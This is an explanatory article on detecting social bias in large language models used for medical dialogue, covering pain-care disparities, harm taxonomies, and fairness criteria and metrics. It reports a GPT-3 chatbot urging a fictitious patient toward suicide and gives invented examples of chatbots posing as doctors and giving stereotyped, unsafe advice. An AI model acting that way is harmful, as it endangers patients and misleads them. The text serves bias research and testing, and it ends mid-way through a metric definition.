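# Detecting bias in large language models with taxonomies of harm, and applying them to medical dialogue

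## Medical chatbots, unequal care and the meaning of bias

Bias in medical artificial intelligence is a system's tendency to serve some groups of patients worse than others without a good medical reason. Researchers look for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, because patients now describe their symptoms to them and clinicians consult them about cases. Much of this work starts from a taxonomy of harm, an organised list of the ways a system's output can injure or wrong people. Testers use the list to decide which cases to give a model and which differences in its answers to count.

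### How a chatbot answers a patient

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast amount of text by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and correcting its errors. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, makes it follow instructions. When someone types a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, because always picking the most likely token tends to produce stilted, repetitive prose. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

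The same question can therefore get different answers. Suppose that, at the decisive point in a reply about when to see a doctor, the model gives "today" a probability of 0.7 and "this week" 0.3. Of ten people who type identical words, about seven will be told "today" and three "this week". Turning the randomness down does not entirely remove this variation. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites work in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models set to give the same output every time. So chance alone may explain why two patients get different advice, and a tester has to rule it out before speaking of bias.

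In medical dialogue, a conversation of several turns, a model can do many of the things a doctor does by talking. It can take a history, asking when the pain began and which drugs the patient takes. It can list the conditions that might explain the symptoms (a differential diagnosis) and judge how urgently the patient needs care (triage). Patients also ask it to explain test results or treatments, and clinicians use the same kind of model to draft notes or get a second opinion on a plan.

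*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, in which 34% said they had used a chatbot for at least one of eight medical purposes. A quarter of all adults had used one to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Such use is growing quickly. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found in its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) that 29% of adults turned to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before.

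Use of chatbots for health varies by race, ethnicity and age. In the Pew survey, 39% of Hispanic and 35% of Black adults used them, compared with 29% of White adults and 17% of people over 65. In an earlier KFF poll, nearly one in five users said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for using them. Some of these users may consult only the chatbot, so no doctor would catch its mistakes.

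### What a model could inherit

Models learn from medical text, much of it written by doctors and patients in health systems that have not treated everyone alike. The usual example is pain, which no blood test or scan measures. Clinicians have to judge it from patients' reports and behavior, which leaves room for assumptions about how much pain different people feel.

Several older American studies found large racial gaps in the assessment and treatment of pain. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites one in which 57% of Black patients with broken limbs received painkillers in an emergency department, compared with 74% of White patients who reported similar pain. In another, physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients. Studies have also found gaps between women and men, though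 less consistently. Young and Matthews describe an emergency-department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, despite similar pain scores.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether false beliefs about biology were linked to the racial gap. They gave 222 White American medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) two written cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. The names and case notes identified one patient as Black and the other as White. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a medication. They also judged a set of statements about racial differences, 11 of them false, such as that Black people's blood clots more quickly.

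About half the trainees thought at least one false statement was possibly, probably or definitely true. Forty percent of first-year students and a quarter of the 28 residents accepted the false claim that Black people have thicker skin. Trainees who held more of these beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's. They were also about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend suitable pain relief for the Black patient. "Suitable" meant the kind of drug that most of ten experienced physicians had chosen.

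Trainees with fewer false beliefs made the opposite error, rating the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, though they treated the two patients equally well. Across the whole group, the researchers found no effect of race on pain ratings, so comparing only the averages would have missed this pattern. The patients were also hypothetical, and although beliefs correlated with judgements, the experiment did not show that one caused the other.

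More recent records of real care are mixed. *Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures* (Jehle, Paul et al., 2024) compared Black and White emergency patients of the same age and sex at 57 US healthcare organisations. Between 2003 and 2008, 14.4% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients received an opioid within a day or so. By 2021–2023, the figures were 45.0% and 44.8%. This is strong evidence that one gap has closed, at least in the large academic hospitals that dominate the database. But the records showed only whether a patient received any opioid, so the study could not detect differences in dose or waiting time.

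Thompson, Stathi and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication*, analysed 94,422 primary care visits for pain between 1999 and 2019 and found no difference in opioid prescribing between Black and White patients. Hispanic patients, however, received opioids at 11.2% of visits, compared with 14.8% for everyone else. The rate for a combined group of Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American patients was 9.7%, and neither gap clearly narrowed over the two decades. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, write that physicians undertreat Black patients' pain irrespective of setting, a broader claim than these two sets of records support.

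A higher opioid rate does not always mean better care. *“Morbus Mediterraneus” and its impact on medical care in Germany*, which relies mostly on American evidence because German data are scarce, describes a study of pain relief after surgery. In that study, Black patients were 74% more likely than White patients to receive opioids alone instead of a combination of painkillers that works better and carries less risk of dependence. Anyone who only counted opioid prescriptions would have rated those patients as well treated.

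A model could pick up any of this. Text written when the gaps were wide can still be used for training after they have closed, and false beliefs about skin or nerve endings can persist in both old books and new forum posts. But later training may suppress what the model learned from such text. Young and Matthews judge the evidence on whether models reproduce these disparities to be mixed, with results that vary by model generation. The human record is therefore only a reason to suspect that a model reproduces them and to test whether it does.

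Software can pick up inequalities in care without processing any text. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was a conventional statistical predictor, not a language model, and gave each patient a risk score. The hospital under study automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile. At that threshold Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, which means a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

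The program did not use race as an input. The problem was that its makers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to poorer access to care and worse treatment, so low spending looked like good health. In their simulation, closing the health gap between Black and White patients with equal scores raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

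### Groups, harms and equity

In this field, a social group is a set of people who share an identity trait such as sex, race, age, disability or language. The trait need not be biological. Lujan and DiCarlo (2024), in *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences*, stress that racial groups are not genetically discrete, and they use "race" to mean the group people identify with. The hospital records behind the risk-score study also used self-identified race. Invented patients in a test cannot identify themselves, so the tester has to assign them a group, for instance with a label or a name.

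Representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed or addressed. A chatbot that repeats the claim about thicker skin does this kind of harm even if no patient's prescription changes. So does one that advises a lucid 80-year-old woman to let her son handle the conversation.

Allocational harm arises when resources or opportunities are unfairly distributed between groups. The risk program clearly caused this harm by giving places on the care programme to healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black ones. A chatbot would cause the same kind of harm if it sent a man with chest pain for a heart scan but advised a woman with the same history to rest. The two harms can occur together, as when a stereotype about pain leads to a weaker painkiller, but a tester cannot infer one from the other. For example, the trainees with few false beliefs rated their two patients' pain differently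 but treated them alike.

A system can also cause harm by working less well for one group than for another, which is called a performance disparity. For example, an inflamed rash that looks red on pale skin may look purple or brown on dark skin. A chatbot that asks only about redness will miss more infections among dark-skinned patients, even if it uses no slurs and follows no rule about who deserves treatment. One cause is uneven training data. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) notes in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that accuracy can drop substantially when a system's patients differ from those in its training data.

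All three of these problems hinder health equity, which Jehle and colleagues describe as a health system in which a patient's demographic characteristics do not make treatment or outcomes unfair. Health equity differs from identical treatment. If two patients have the same illness and one speaks little English, a consultation without an interpreter treats them identically but leaves one unable to explain what is wrong.

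### Three uses of the word "bias"

The bias described so far is social bias, an unfair difference in how a system treats or portrays social groups. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is wrong in a consistent direction, and the bias is the average estimate minus the true value. A thermometer that reads half a degree too high for everybody has a statistical bias of half a degree but no social bias.

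The reverse can also happen. A model that correctly predicted how rarely doctors prescribe opioids to Hispanic patients would be statistically unbiased as a forecast of medical practice. If it then used that forecast to recommend opioids less often for Hispanic patients than for others with the same condition, it would perpetuate an existing inequality. Improving the model's accuracy would not fix this, because its predictions are already correct.

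Psychologists and physicians use "bias" in a third sense, for habits of thought that distort judgement. One such cognitive bias is anchoring, in which a clinician settles on an early impression and gives too little weight to later information. Anchoring can lead a doctor to miss a stroke in a patient of any race or sex. Models can err in a similar way. In an evaluation of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, covered in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), the chatbot tended to give less urgent triage advice when a relative or friend played down the symptoms. Such an error becomes a social bias when it affects one group more than others, for example if clinicians anchor on anxiety more readily when the patient is a woman.

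### Why the list of harms comes first

Suppose a hospital had asked a tester whether the commercial risk program was biased. A standard check compares the average outcome of Black and White patients who have the same score. In symbols, with *Y* for the outcome and *R* for the score, the program passes if

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White].

If *Y* is the next year's cost, the program very nearly passes. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. If *Y* is the number of chronic conditions, it fails badly, as the figures of 4.8 for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients show. The same mathematics applies to both outcomes and cannot determine which one should count. A tester who had first written down the harm to avoid, sick people missing out on extra care, would have had a reason to choose health over cost.

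Chatbots make the choice harder because their output is open text. A single reply can contain a demeaning remark, a missing referral and a wrong diagnosis. A tester has to read the wording to find the remark, compare recommendations across patients to find the missing referral, and check against a correct answer to find the wrong diagnosis. A model could do well on a test for stereotypes and still send fewer women for heart scans. Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a taxonomy of language model risks in 2022, and Isabel Gallegos and colleagues posted a survey of bias and fairness in 2023. Both are widely used and try to set out the possible harms in advance, but neither was written specifically for medicine, so a medical tester has to translate their general categories into symptoms, referrals and prescriptions.

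## The 2022 taxonomy of language model risks

In autumn 2020, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, began listing the ways language models might harm people. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks at length and illustrated most of them with a short invented dialogue. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) revised the list for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

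To build the 2022 taxonomy, DeepMind's researchers first held horizon-scanning workshops, where people from several disciplines tried to name harms that models had already caused or might soon cause. They then looked for gaps by reading widely, from computer science, philosophy and gender studies to policy papers and news reports. Finally, they grouped the risks by theme. The taxonomy therefore depends on what one company's staff and the writers they read could foresee by about 2021. Weidinger and colleagues call it an evolving framework and expect to add risks over time.

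### Six areas of risk

The taxonomy labels each risk "observed" if researchers had already found evidence of it in language models, or "anticipated" if they had not but the authors thought it likely enough to deserve attention.

| Area | Observed by 2022 | Anticipated in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; hate speech and offensive language; exclusionary norms; lower performance for some languages and groups | None |
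| Information hazards | Leaking private or sensitive information | Correctly inferring such information |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from poor information, for example in medicine or law | None |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Help with cyberattacks; fraud and targeted manipulation; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
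| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes implied by a chatbot's apparent gender or ethnicity | Overreliance on human-like systems; exploiting trust to obtain private information; nudging, deception or manipulation |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Environmental cost of running models | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work; unequal access to the benefits |

The abstract of the 2022 paper gives 21 risks, but the headings list 20, ten observed and ten anticipated. The difference probably comes from revisions to the 2021 report. The 2022 paper merges two of the report's risks (leaking secrets, and leading users to act unethically) into neighbouring ones and splits a third, on exploiting trust and manipulating users, in two. It also renames "toxic language" as hate speech and offensive language.

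Between the two versions, the label for disinformation changed from "anticipated" to "observed", and the label for unequal access changed from "observed" to "anticipated". The labels are partly a matter of judgement, since both versions cite much the same evidence on disinformation, including a student who used GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, to write convincing fake news.

In the 2022 paper, a risk can count as "observed" even if nobody was hurt. The paper's main medical evidence comes from a group of medical practitioners who tested a chatbot built on GPT-3. They asked it whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it replied "I think you should".

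### The four risks of the first area

The first area matters most for bias, and its four risks arise in the same way. A model that is good at reproducing the patterns in its training text will also reproduce any prejudice in that text. On this account, the harm results from training that works as intended, so Weidinger and colleagues expected it to appear unless developers took steps against it.

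**Stereotypes and unfair discrimination.** Training text reflects past injustice, and some communities wrote far more of that text than others. Models can also exaggerate a small bias in their data. In one study that both versions cite, GPT-3 completed an analogy by linking "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. The harm may be representational, as in that example, or allocational, if someone uses the model to make decisions about people.

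Removing the word that triggers a bias may not remove the bias. The 2021 report describes a program at Amazon that ranked job applicants and marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Its developers corrected for this, but the program still disadvantaged women because it had learned from the company's past hiring. The hospital risk score that did not use race as an input failed in a similar way. Weidinger and colleagues cite it as evidence that unfair bias was already well documented.

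**Hate speech and offensive language.** Insults, threats and slurs are common online, so models learn them. Researchers had found that even harmless-looking prompts could lead to offensive text. Filters meant to block such language wrongly flag the language of marginalised groups more often than that of others, and can mistake sex education for adult content. In a medical chatbot, a filter like that might block a patient's question about a sexually transmitted infection.

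**Exclusionary norms.** A model learns assumptions about what is normal from the language it is trained on. Its answers may then exclude some people without insulting them. The paper's example is a definition of "family" as a married man and woman with their own biological child. A medical chatbot that asked every pregnant patient about her husband would also exclude some people. Because training text comes from a particular period, a model can also preserve norms that society has since dropped.

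The evidence for this risk is thinner than for the other three. The 2022 paper relies mainly on a finding that GPT-3 favoured common answers over correct but rare ones, such as "America" where the right answer was a town in Namibia. This shows a preference for familiar answers, but it is weak evidence that the model excludes groups of people. The 2021 report also suggests a technical cause, which is that software commonly picks the most probable next word and so always produces the majority view. Chatbots that pick words at random according to their probabilities should do this less, although they will still produce the majority view most often.

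**Lower performance for some languages and groups.** A chatbot that asks only about redness, and so misses infections on dark skin, shows this kind of performance disparity. Weidinger and colleagues trace it mainly to missing data. More than 80 million people speak Javanese, for example, but nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data for it. The way models split text into tokens may also suit English better than languages with more complicated word forms.

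A model can do worse with language used by a group, such as a question in African American English, or with language about a group. In medicine, poor handling of language about a group might mean vague answers about a disease that mostly affects people whom medical writers have neglected. Poor handling of a group's own language can be hard to detect because users adapt. Someone who usually mixes two languages may type only in English because the chatbot copes better with it, and the tester then sees a good answer but not what the patient left out. The 2021 report therefore recommends asking users how they change their wording to get a useful reply, rather than whether they can get one.

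Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released between 2018 and 2021, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher. It makes the mechanisms plausible, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how often a 2026 chatbot will show the same behaviour.

### Stereotypes that a single answer cannot show

The 2021 report distinguishes two forms of stereotyping, following work by Khalifa and colleagues. One of these, pointwise stereotyping, is visible in a single output. If a chatbot tells a patient that Black people have thicker skin, a tester can identify the problem from that reply alone.

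Distributional stereotyping is visible only when someone compares many outputs, because each one may look harmless on its own. The report's example is a model that uses passive verbs more often with women's names than with men's. The stereotyping can also be an omission, as when a model writes hundreds of fantasy stories and never makes the villain a woman.

Suppose, in a medical case, that men and women describe identical chest pain to a chatbot, and it suggests anxiety as the cause in 30% of its replies to women and 10% of its replies to men. In symbols,

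P(anxiety | woman) = 0.3 and P(anxiety | man) = 0.1.

Anxiety can cause chest pain, so a doctor might accept any one of these replies. If a tester reads one reply to a woman and one to a man, the chance that only the woman's reply mentions anxiety is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. The chance that only the man's does is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. In the remaining 66% of cases, the two replies look alike on this point. The tester will usually miss the threefold difference, and will occasionally conclude that the model is biased against men.

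The 2022 paper addresses this distinction only by noting that some stereotypes may be detectable only over multiple samples. The distinction deserves more attention in medicine, because few current chatbots are likely to state a prejudice about pain openly, whereas a bias in how often they attribute symptoms to anxiety could easily go unnoticed.

### Where medicine and conversation appear

The taxonomy covers medicine mainly under misinformation, not as an area of its own. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a user who is harmed after receiving false information about a drug dosage. A model can produce such errors because it learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence need not be true. Two of the older models they discuss did not reliably distinguish between sentences with almost the same wording, such as "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly".

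The longer report adds an invented dialogue in which a user has a sudden headache, nausea and double vision, and the model attributes them to a hangover. These symptoms can be signs of an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. The authors also count omitting critical information as a possible cause of harm, so a reply can belong in this area even if every sentence in it is true.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that a language model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it. Whether it does more harm overall depends on how much more people rely on it, which the report does not measure. The argument is more relevant now that a third of American adults have used chatbots for medical purposes.

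The taxonomy lists the risks of conversation under human-computer interaction. People may trust a chatbot too much because it sounds human, and the 2021 report gives the example of a chatbot that tells an anxious user it is a qualified therapist. People may also reveal more to a chatbot that sounds human. In one study cited in both versions, users disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. The authors treat this as a privacy risk, but a patient who admits to a chatbot how much he drinks may also get better advice. The taxonomy leaves out that benefit because it covers only risks.

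The 2022 taxonomy separates misinformation from discrimination, but a medical tester needs to consider them together. It classifies a wrong dosage as misinformation regardless of who receives it, and nothing in that category calls for checking whether some groups receive more wrong dosages than others.

### One reply under several headings

Suppose a 62-year-old woman in Java writes to a chatbot in a mixture of Javanese and English. Her chest has felt tight since the morning, she is sweating, and her left arm aches. She may be having a heart attack and needs an ambulance. The chatbot doesn't understand the Javanese words for the pain in her arm. Claiming to be her doctor, it reassures her that women her age often feel like this when they are worried and tells her to rest for a week.

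The advice to rest is misinformation that could cause material harm. A doctor can tell this from the reply alone by comparing it with what the symptoms called for. The misunderstanding of the Javanese complaint suggests lower performance for some languages. To confirm this, a tester would have to send the same complaint in English and see whether the advice improved.

The remark about worried women is recognizable as a stereotype from the reply alone. Whether the chatbot also gives women worse advice than men is a distributional question, so answering it requires comparing many replies to women with many replies to men. The chatbot's claim to be her doctor belongs under human-computer interaction, because it may persuade her to stay at home. Testing whether the claim persuades people would require a study of actual users.

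Problems under different headings may also need different fixes. More Javanese training text might help the chatbot recognise the pain in her arm, but it would not stop the chatbot from posing as a doctor. A tester who files each reply only under its most obvious heading will record this one as a medical error and will not record the possible bias against women or Javanese speakers.

### Is the taxonomy too broad?

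Weidinger and colleagues limited their paper to "raw" language models, meaning models before someone builds them into a particular product. They explicitly excluded risks that depend on the application, such as those of psychotherapy chatbots, except when discussing general conversational agents. They also excluded models that combine text with images, so a chatbot that examines a photograph of a rash falls outside the taxonomy for both reasons.

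These exclusions matter because a medical product includes more than its model. A hospital may give the model standing instructions, let it search patient records, and have a nurse read its replies before anyone else sees them. Each choice affects who could be harmed. The 2021 report acknowledges that it is hard to say which communities a model will affect before anyone has decided what it is for.

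In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made this a general criticism. They value taxonomies such as this one as an overview of possible harms, but consider them "too broad for individual risk assessments". A model's tendency to make things up is dangerous when someone wants political information, but may hardly matter when someone is writing a novel. An assessor who works through the whole taxonomy for every product will spend time on risks that cannot arise in that product, and still won't know under what conditions the others would cause harm.

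Their alternative is a set of short documents called risk cards, one for each specific risk. Each card describes the risk, who could suffer which kind of harm, and what has to happen before the harm occurs. It also includes sample prompts and the harmful text they produced. An assessor picks the cards that fit the product and then probes the model by hand. A card on wrong dosages, for instance, might identify the patient as the person at risk and specify that the harm occurs if she takes the drug before a pharmacist checks the dose.

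The first of the 2022 paper's three goals is to map possible challenges for research. According to the paper, what counts as "safe enough" may depend on the application, with stricter standards where the stakes are higher. Derczynski and colleagues themselves label their cards with the taxonomy's categories and suggest using those labels to find the relevant cards.

This reply is mostly right, but it does not fully answer the criticism. The paper also aims to help organisations that work on language models make responsible decisions, and these organisations have to decide about particular products. The criticism therefore applies to anyone who treats the taxonomy as a finished checklist for a medical chatbot, but much less to someone who uses it to decide what to investigate.

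Several of the original authors later moved closer to the critics' view. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue that context determines whether a model's capability will cause harm. They propose evaluating three layers: the system's outputs, people's interactions with it, and its effects on society. Most testing at the time covered only the first layer. For a symptom checker, the first layer would cover whether it gives wrong advice, the second whether patients follow that advice, and the third would include its effect on existing gaps in care between groups.

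### How later researchers used it

In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) turned the 2021 version into a test. They dropped the environmental and economic area and divided the other five into 12 types of harm. They then wrote, with GPT-4's help, 939 questions that a responsible model should refuse, rebut or answer only with general advice and a suitable warning. Three people judged the replies of six models. The number of harmful replies ranged from 3 for Meta's LLaMA-2 to 85 for ChatGLM2, a Chinese open model.

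The conversion lost much of what a medical tester would want, including exclusionary norms and lower performance, which are not among the 12 types. They were probably left out because a weakness such as poor Javanese shows up in ordinary questions that a model ought to answer, and this dataset contains none, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The questions about stereotypes usually state a prejudice openly and invite the model to agree, so they can reveal pointwise stereotyping but not a difference in how the model treats two patients.

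Only 63 of the 939 questions ask for medical, legal or financial advice, and all are in English and consist of a single turn. Wang and colleagues give an example of the harm that a single turn can miss. One question asks for help interpreting blood test results, and a model that replies only that it would be happy to help has done nothing harmful yet, but the interpretation it would give next could be dangerous.

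Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the 2023 version with another taxonomy and used the result to classify 499 publicly reported incidents. They recorded only the most severe harms, up to two per incident, so at least one of the categories that apply to the Javanese patient's case would have been left out. The databases they used also define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up gradually are unlikely to appear there, as Li and colleagues point out. For example, if a chatbot attributed women's symptoms to anxiety slightly too often, no patient could know that it had happened to her.

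The largest reuse of the 2022 taxonomy is in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) started from the taxonomy for their main classification because it was among the most cited and most comprehensive they had found. They tried to fit every risk into its six areas and changed the categories when a risk did not fit. The risks that most often did not fit were failures of AI systems themselves, security weaknesses, and competition between developers or poor regulation. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

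The six areas of the 2022 taxonomy are still recognisable in the later taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues. Unequal performance across groups has its own subdomain, but exclusionary norms no longer do. The researchers accept that a risk can belong to several domains, but they filed each under the most relevant one and have not tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way. Their search also left out frameworks for a single sector. They suggest that users in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, might do better with a taxonomy made for that field.

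## Definitions, fairness criteria and metrics in the 2023 survey

The 2022 taxonomy lists harms but does not explain how to measure them. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) deals mostly with measurement. The survey, first posted in 2023, covers only harms to social groups, so it leaves out risks such as cyberattacks and environmental damage. It defines harms, sets out formal fairness criteria, and catalogues metrics, test datasets and methods for reducing bias.

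### Nine kinds of harm

Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. They accept that the term is subjective and criticise much earlier research for measuring "bias" without stating whom it harms and why. Their table lists seven representational harms and two allocational harms.

| Harm | Meaning | Invented medical example |
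|---|---|---|
| *Representational* | | |
| Derogatory language | Slurs, insults and other demeaning words | Calling a patient with an addiction a "junkie" |
| Disparate system performance | Poorer understanding or output for one group or dialect | Misreading symptoms written in African American English |
| Erasure | Omitting a group's language or experiences | Advice on cervical screening that never mentions transgender men |
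| Exclusionary norms | Treating the dominant group as the normal case | Assuming that a child's parents are a mother and a father |
| Misrepresentation | Generalising to a whole group from an unrepresentative sample | Assuming that no autistic patient can live alone |
| Stereotyping | A negative, fixed generalisation about a group | Suspecting a homeless patient in pain of wanting drugs |
| Toxicity | Language that attacks a group or incites hatred of it | Blaming immigrants for tuberculosis in abusive terms |
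| *Allocational* | | |
| Direct discrimination | Unequal treatment because of group membership | Offering a heart scan to a man but not to a woman with the same history |
| Indirect discrimination | Unequal treatment through an apparently neutral factor | Giving lower priority to patients from certain postcodes |

In the survey's example of indirect discrimination, healthcare tools built on language models may make care less equal by relying on proxies, which are facts that look neutral but vary with a patient's group. The hospital risk score that used cost as a proxy for need did this, although it was not a language model.

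Direct and indirect discrimination, the two allocational harms, need different tests. A tester can look for direct discrimination by changing only the patient's stated group and checking whether the advice changes. This test can miss indirect discrimination, because the patient's postcode, which can act as a proxy for group, stays the same.

In their 2023 survey, Gallegos and colleagues classify disparate system performance as a representational harm, which works poorly in medicine. A chatbot that misses infections on dark skin can leave someone seriously ill without portraying anyone badly. Although they warn that their categories overlap and that representational harms can lead to allocational ones, a medical tester should still count such misses as clinical errors.

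### Group fairness and individual fairness

Group fairness requires a chosen statistic to be nearly equal across groups. If *M*(*G*) is the statistic for group *G*, and ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate, then for every pair of groups

|*M*(*G*) − *M*(*G*′)| ≤ ε.

Suppose a chatbot judges the urgency of 100 cases from each of two groups. It under-triages 18 cases from group A and 27 from group B, rating them as less urgent than they are. The tester has set ε at 5 percentage points. The difference in rates is |0.18 − 0.27| = 0.09, or 9 points, so the chatbot fails.

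With only 100 cases per group, though, chance could explain much of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 21 points. With the same rates and 1,000 cases per group, the interval would run from about 5.4 to 12.6 points, and the tester could be fairly confident that the true gap exceeded the tolerance.

The definition doesn't specify which statistic to compare, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose the chatbot also over-triages 14 cases from group A and 5 from group B. It then makes 32 errors in each group, so it passes a test of equal accuracy, with 68% for both. But 27 of group B's errors are under-triage, the more dangerous kind, compared with 18 of group A's.

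Group fairness can also hide unfairness to people who belong to two groups at once. If a chatbot under-triages 30% of Black women and of White men but 10% of Black men and of White women, and the four groups are equally large, the rate is 20% for each race and each sex.

Individual fairness compares people instead of averages. It requires a model to treat similar individuals similarly:

*D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′).

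Here *f*(*x*) is the set of probabilities the model gives its possible answers for person *x*. *D* measures how far apart two such sets are, and *d* measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task. Suppose a chatbot tells one patient to see a doctor "today" with probability 0.7 and "this week" with probability 0.3, but gives another patient each answer with probability 0.5. By a standard measure, the two sets of probabilities are 0.2 apart. If doctors consider the patients almost identical and set *d* at 0.05, the chatbot fails the criterion because 0.2 is greater than 0.05.

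Somebody has to choose *d*, which is difficult. For two patients with chest pain, one aged 30 and the other 70, doctors would have to put a number on how much age should matter.

Both definitions also come from systems that return a label, such as "approve" or "reject" for a loan, whereas a chatbot returns paragraphs. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024), another survey, therefore applies group fairness to the model's internal representations of words, so that "doctor" should be no closer to words for men than to words for women. This is a different property from equal care, but a medical tester can keep the original definition by first converting each reply into a label, such as a triage level.

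### Five criteria for text

Gallegos and colleagues offer five further criteria that suit text better. They present these as options because they think no single definition of fairness fits every use. Below, *f*(*X*) is the model's output for an input *X*.

*Fairness through unawareness* requires the output to stay the same when the tester deletes every word that identifies a social group:

*f*(*X*) = *f*(*X* without identity words).

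This criterion is easy to satisfy but guarantees little. The hospital risk score met it simply by not using race, yet still disadvantaged Black patients.

*Invariance* requires the output to stay the same when the tester replaces one group with another. If *X*ᵢ mentions group *i* and *X*ⱼ is the same text with group *j*, then

*f*(*X*ᵢ) ≡ *f*(*X*ⱼ),

where ≡ means "the same according to a chosen rule". Demanding identical wording would be too strict, because replies also vary by chance. A more useful rule is that both replies recommend the same triage level or drug. Counterfactual patient tests apply this criterion to medicine, although some differences between patients do call for different care.

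The third and fourth criteria concern associations between words. *Equal social group associations* requires a neutral word *w*, one that should have nothing to do with group membership, to be equally likely for each group:

P(*w* | group *i*) = P(*w* | group *j*).

A chatbot that suggests anxiety to 30% of women and 10% of men with the same chest pain fails this. *Equal neutral associations* runs in the other direction. It starts from a neutral context *W* and requires the matching identity words *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ to be equally likely:

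P(*a*ᵢ | *W*) = P(*a*ⱼ | *W*).

After "The surgeon washed", for example, "his" should be as likely as "her".

*Replicated distributions* drops the demand for equality. The model's word frequencies for a group must instead match those in a reference dataset *D*:

P(*w* | *G*) in the output = P(*w* | *G*) in *D*.

With accurate disease statistics as the reference, a model could mention lupus more often to women, who get it far more often than men. If the reference were past opioid prescriptions, the same criterion would require the model to reproduce past undertreatment. No model can satisfy both this criterion and equal social group associations whenever a word's frequency in the reference differs between groups.

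A model can pass invariance and still fail group fairness. Take the same under-triage rates of 18% and 27%, but suppose now that every patient is having a heart attack. Some write that they have "crushing chest pain", and others that they feel "heavy and worn out". The chatbot ignores stated identity completely. It under-triages 12% of the first kind of message and 42% of the second. In group A, 20% of patients use the vaguer description, and in group B 50% do:

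Group A: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 42% = 18%

Group B: 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 42% = 27%

If the tester changes only the stated group in any of these messages, the advice stays the same, so the chatbot passes. The 9-point gap is still there, because it comes from how the patients write. To find it, the tester needs messages in the words that each group uses.

Conversely, a chatbot's overall error rates could match for women and men even though changing the patient's sex often changed its answer. This could happen if it gave women worse advice about chest pain and men worse advice about depression.

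### Three families of metric

Gallegos and colleagues sort metrics by what they use from the model: embeddings, probabilities or generated text.

An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a word or sentence inside a model. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

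The best-known embedding metric is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. A tester chooses two sets of identity words, such as words for men (*A*₁) and for women (*A*₂), and two sets of neutral words, such as surgical jobs (*W*₁) and nursing jobs (*W*₂). For each identity word *a*, the tester calculates

*s*(*a*) = average cosine similarity to *W*₁ − average cosine similarity to *W*₂.

If "man" has an average similarity of 0.35 to the surgical words and 0.25 to the nursing words, then *s*(man) = 0.10. The final score compares the two sets of identity words:

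WEAT = (average *s* over *A*₁ − average *s* over *A*₂) ÷ standard deviation of *s* over all identity words.

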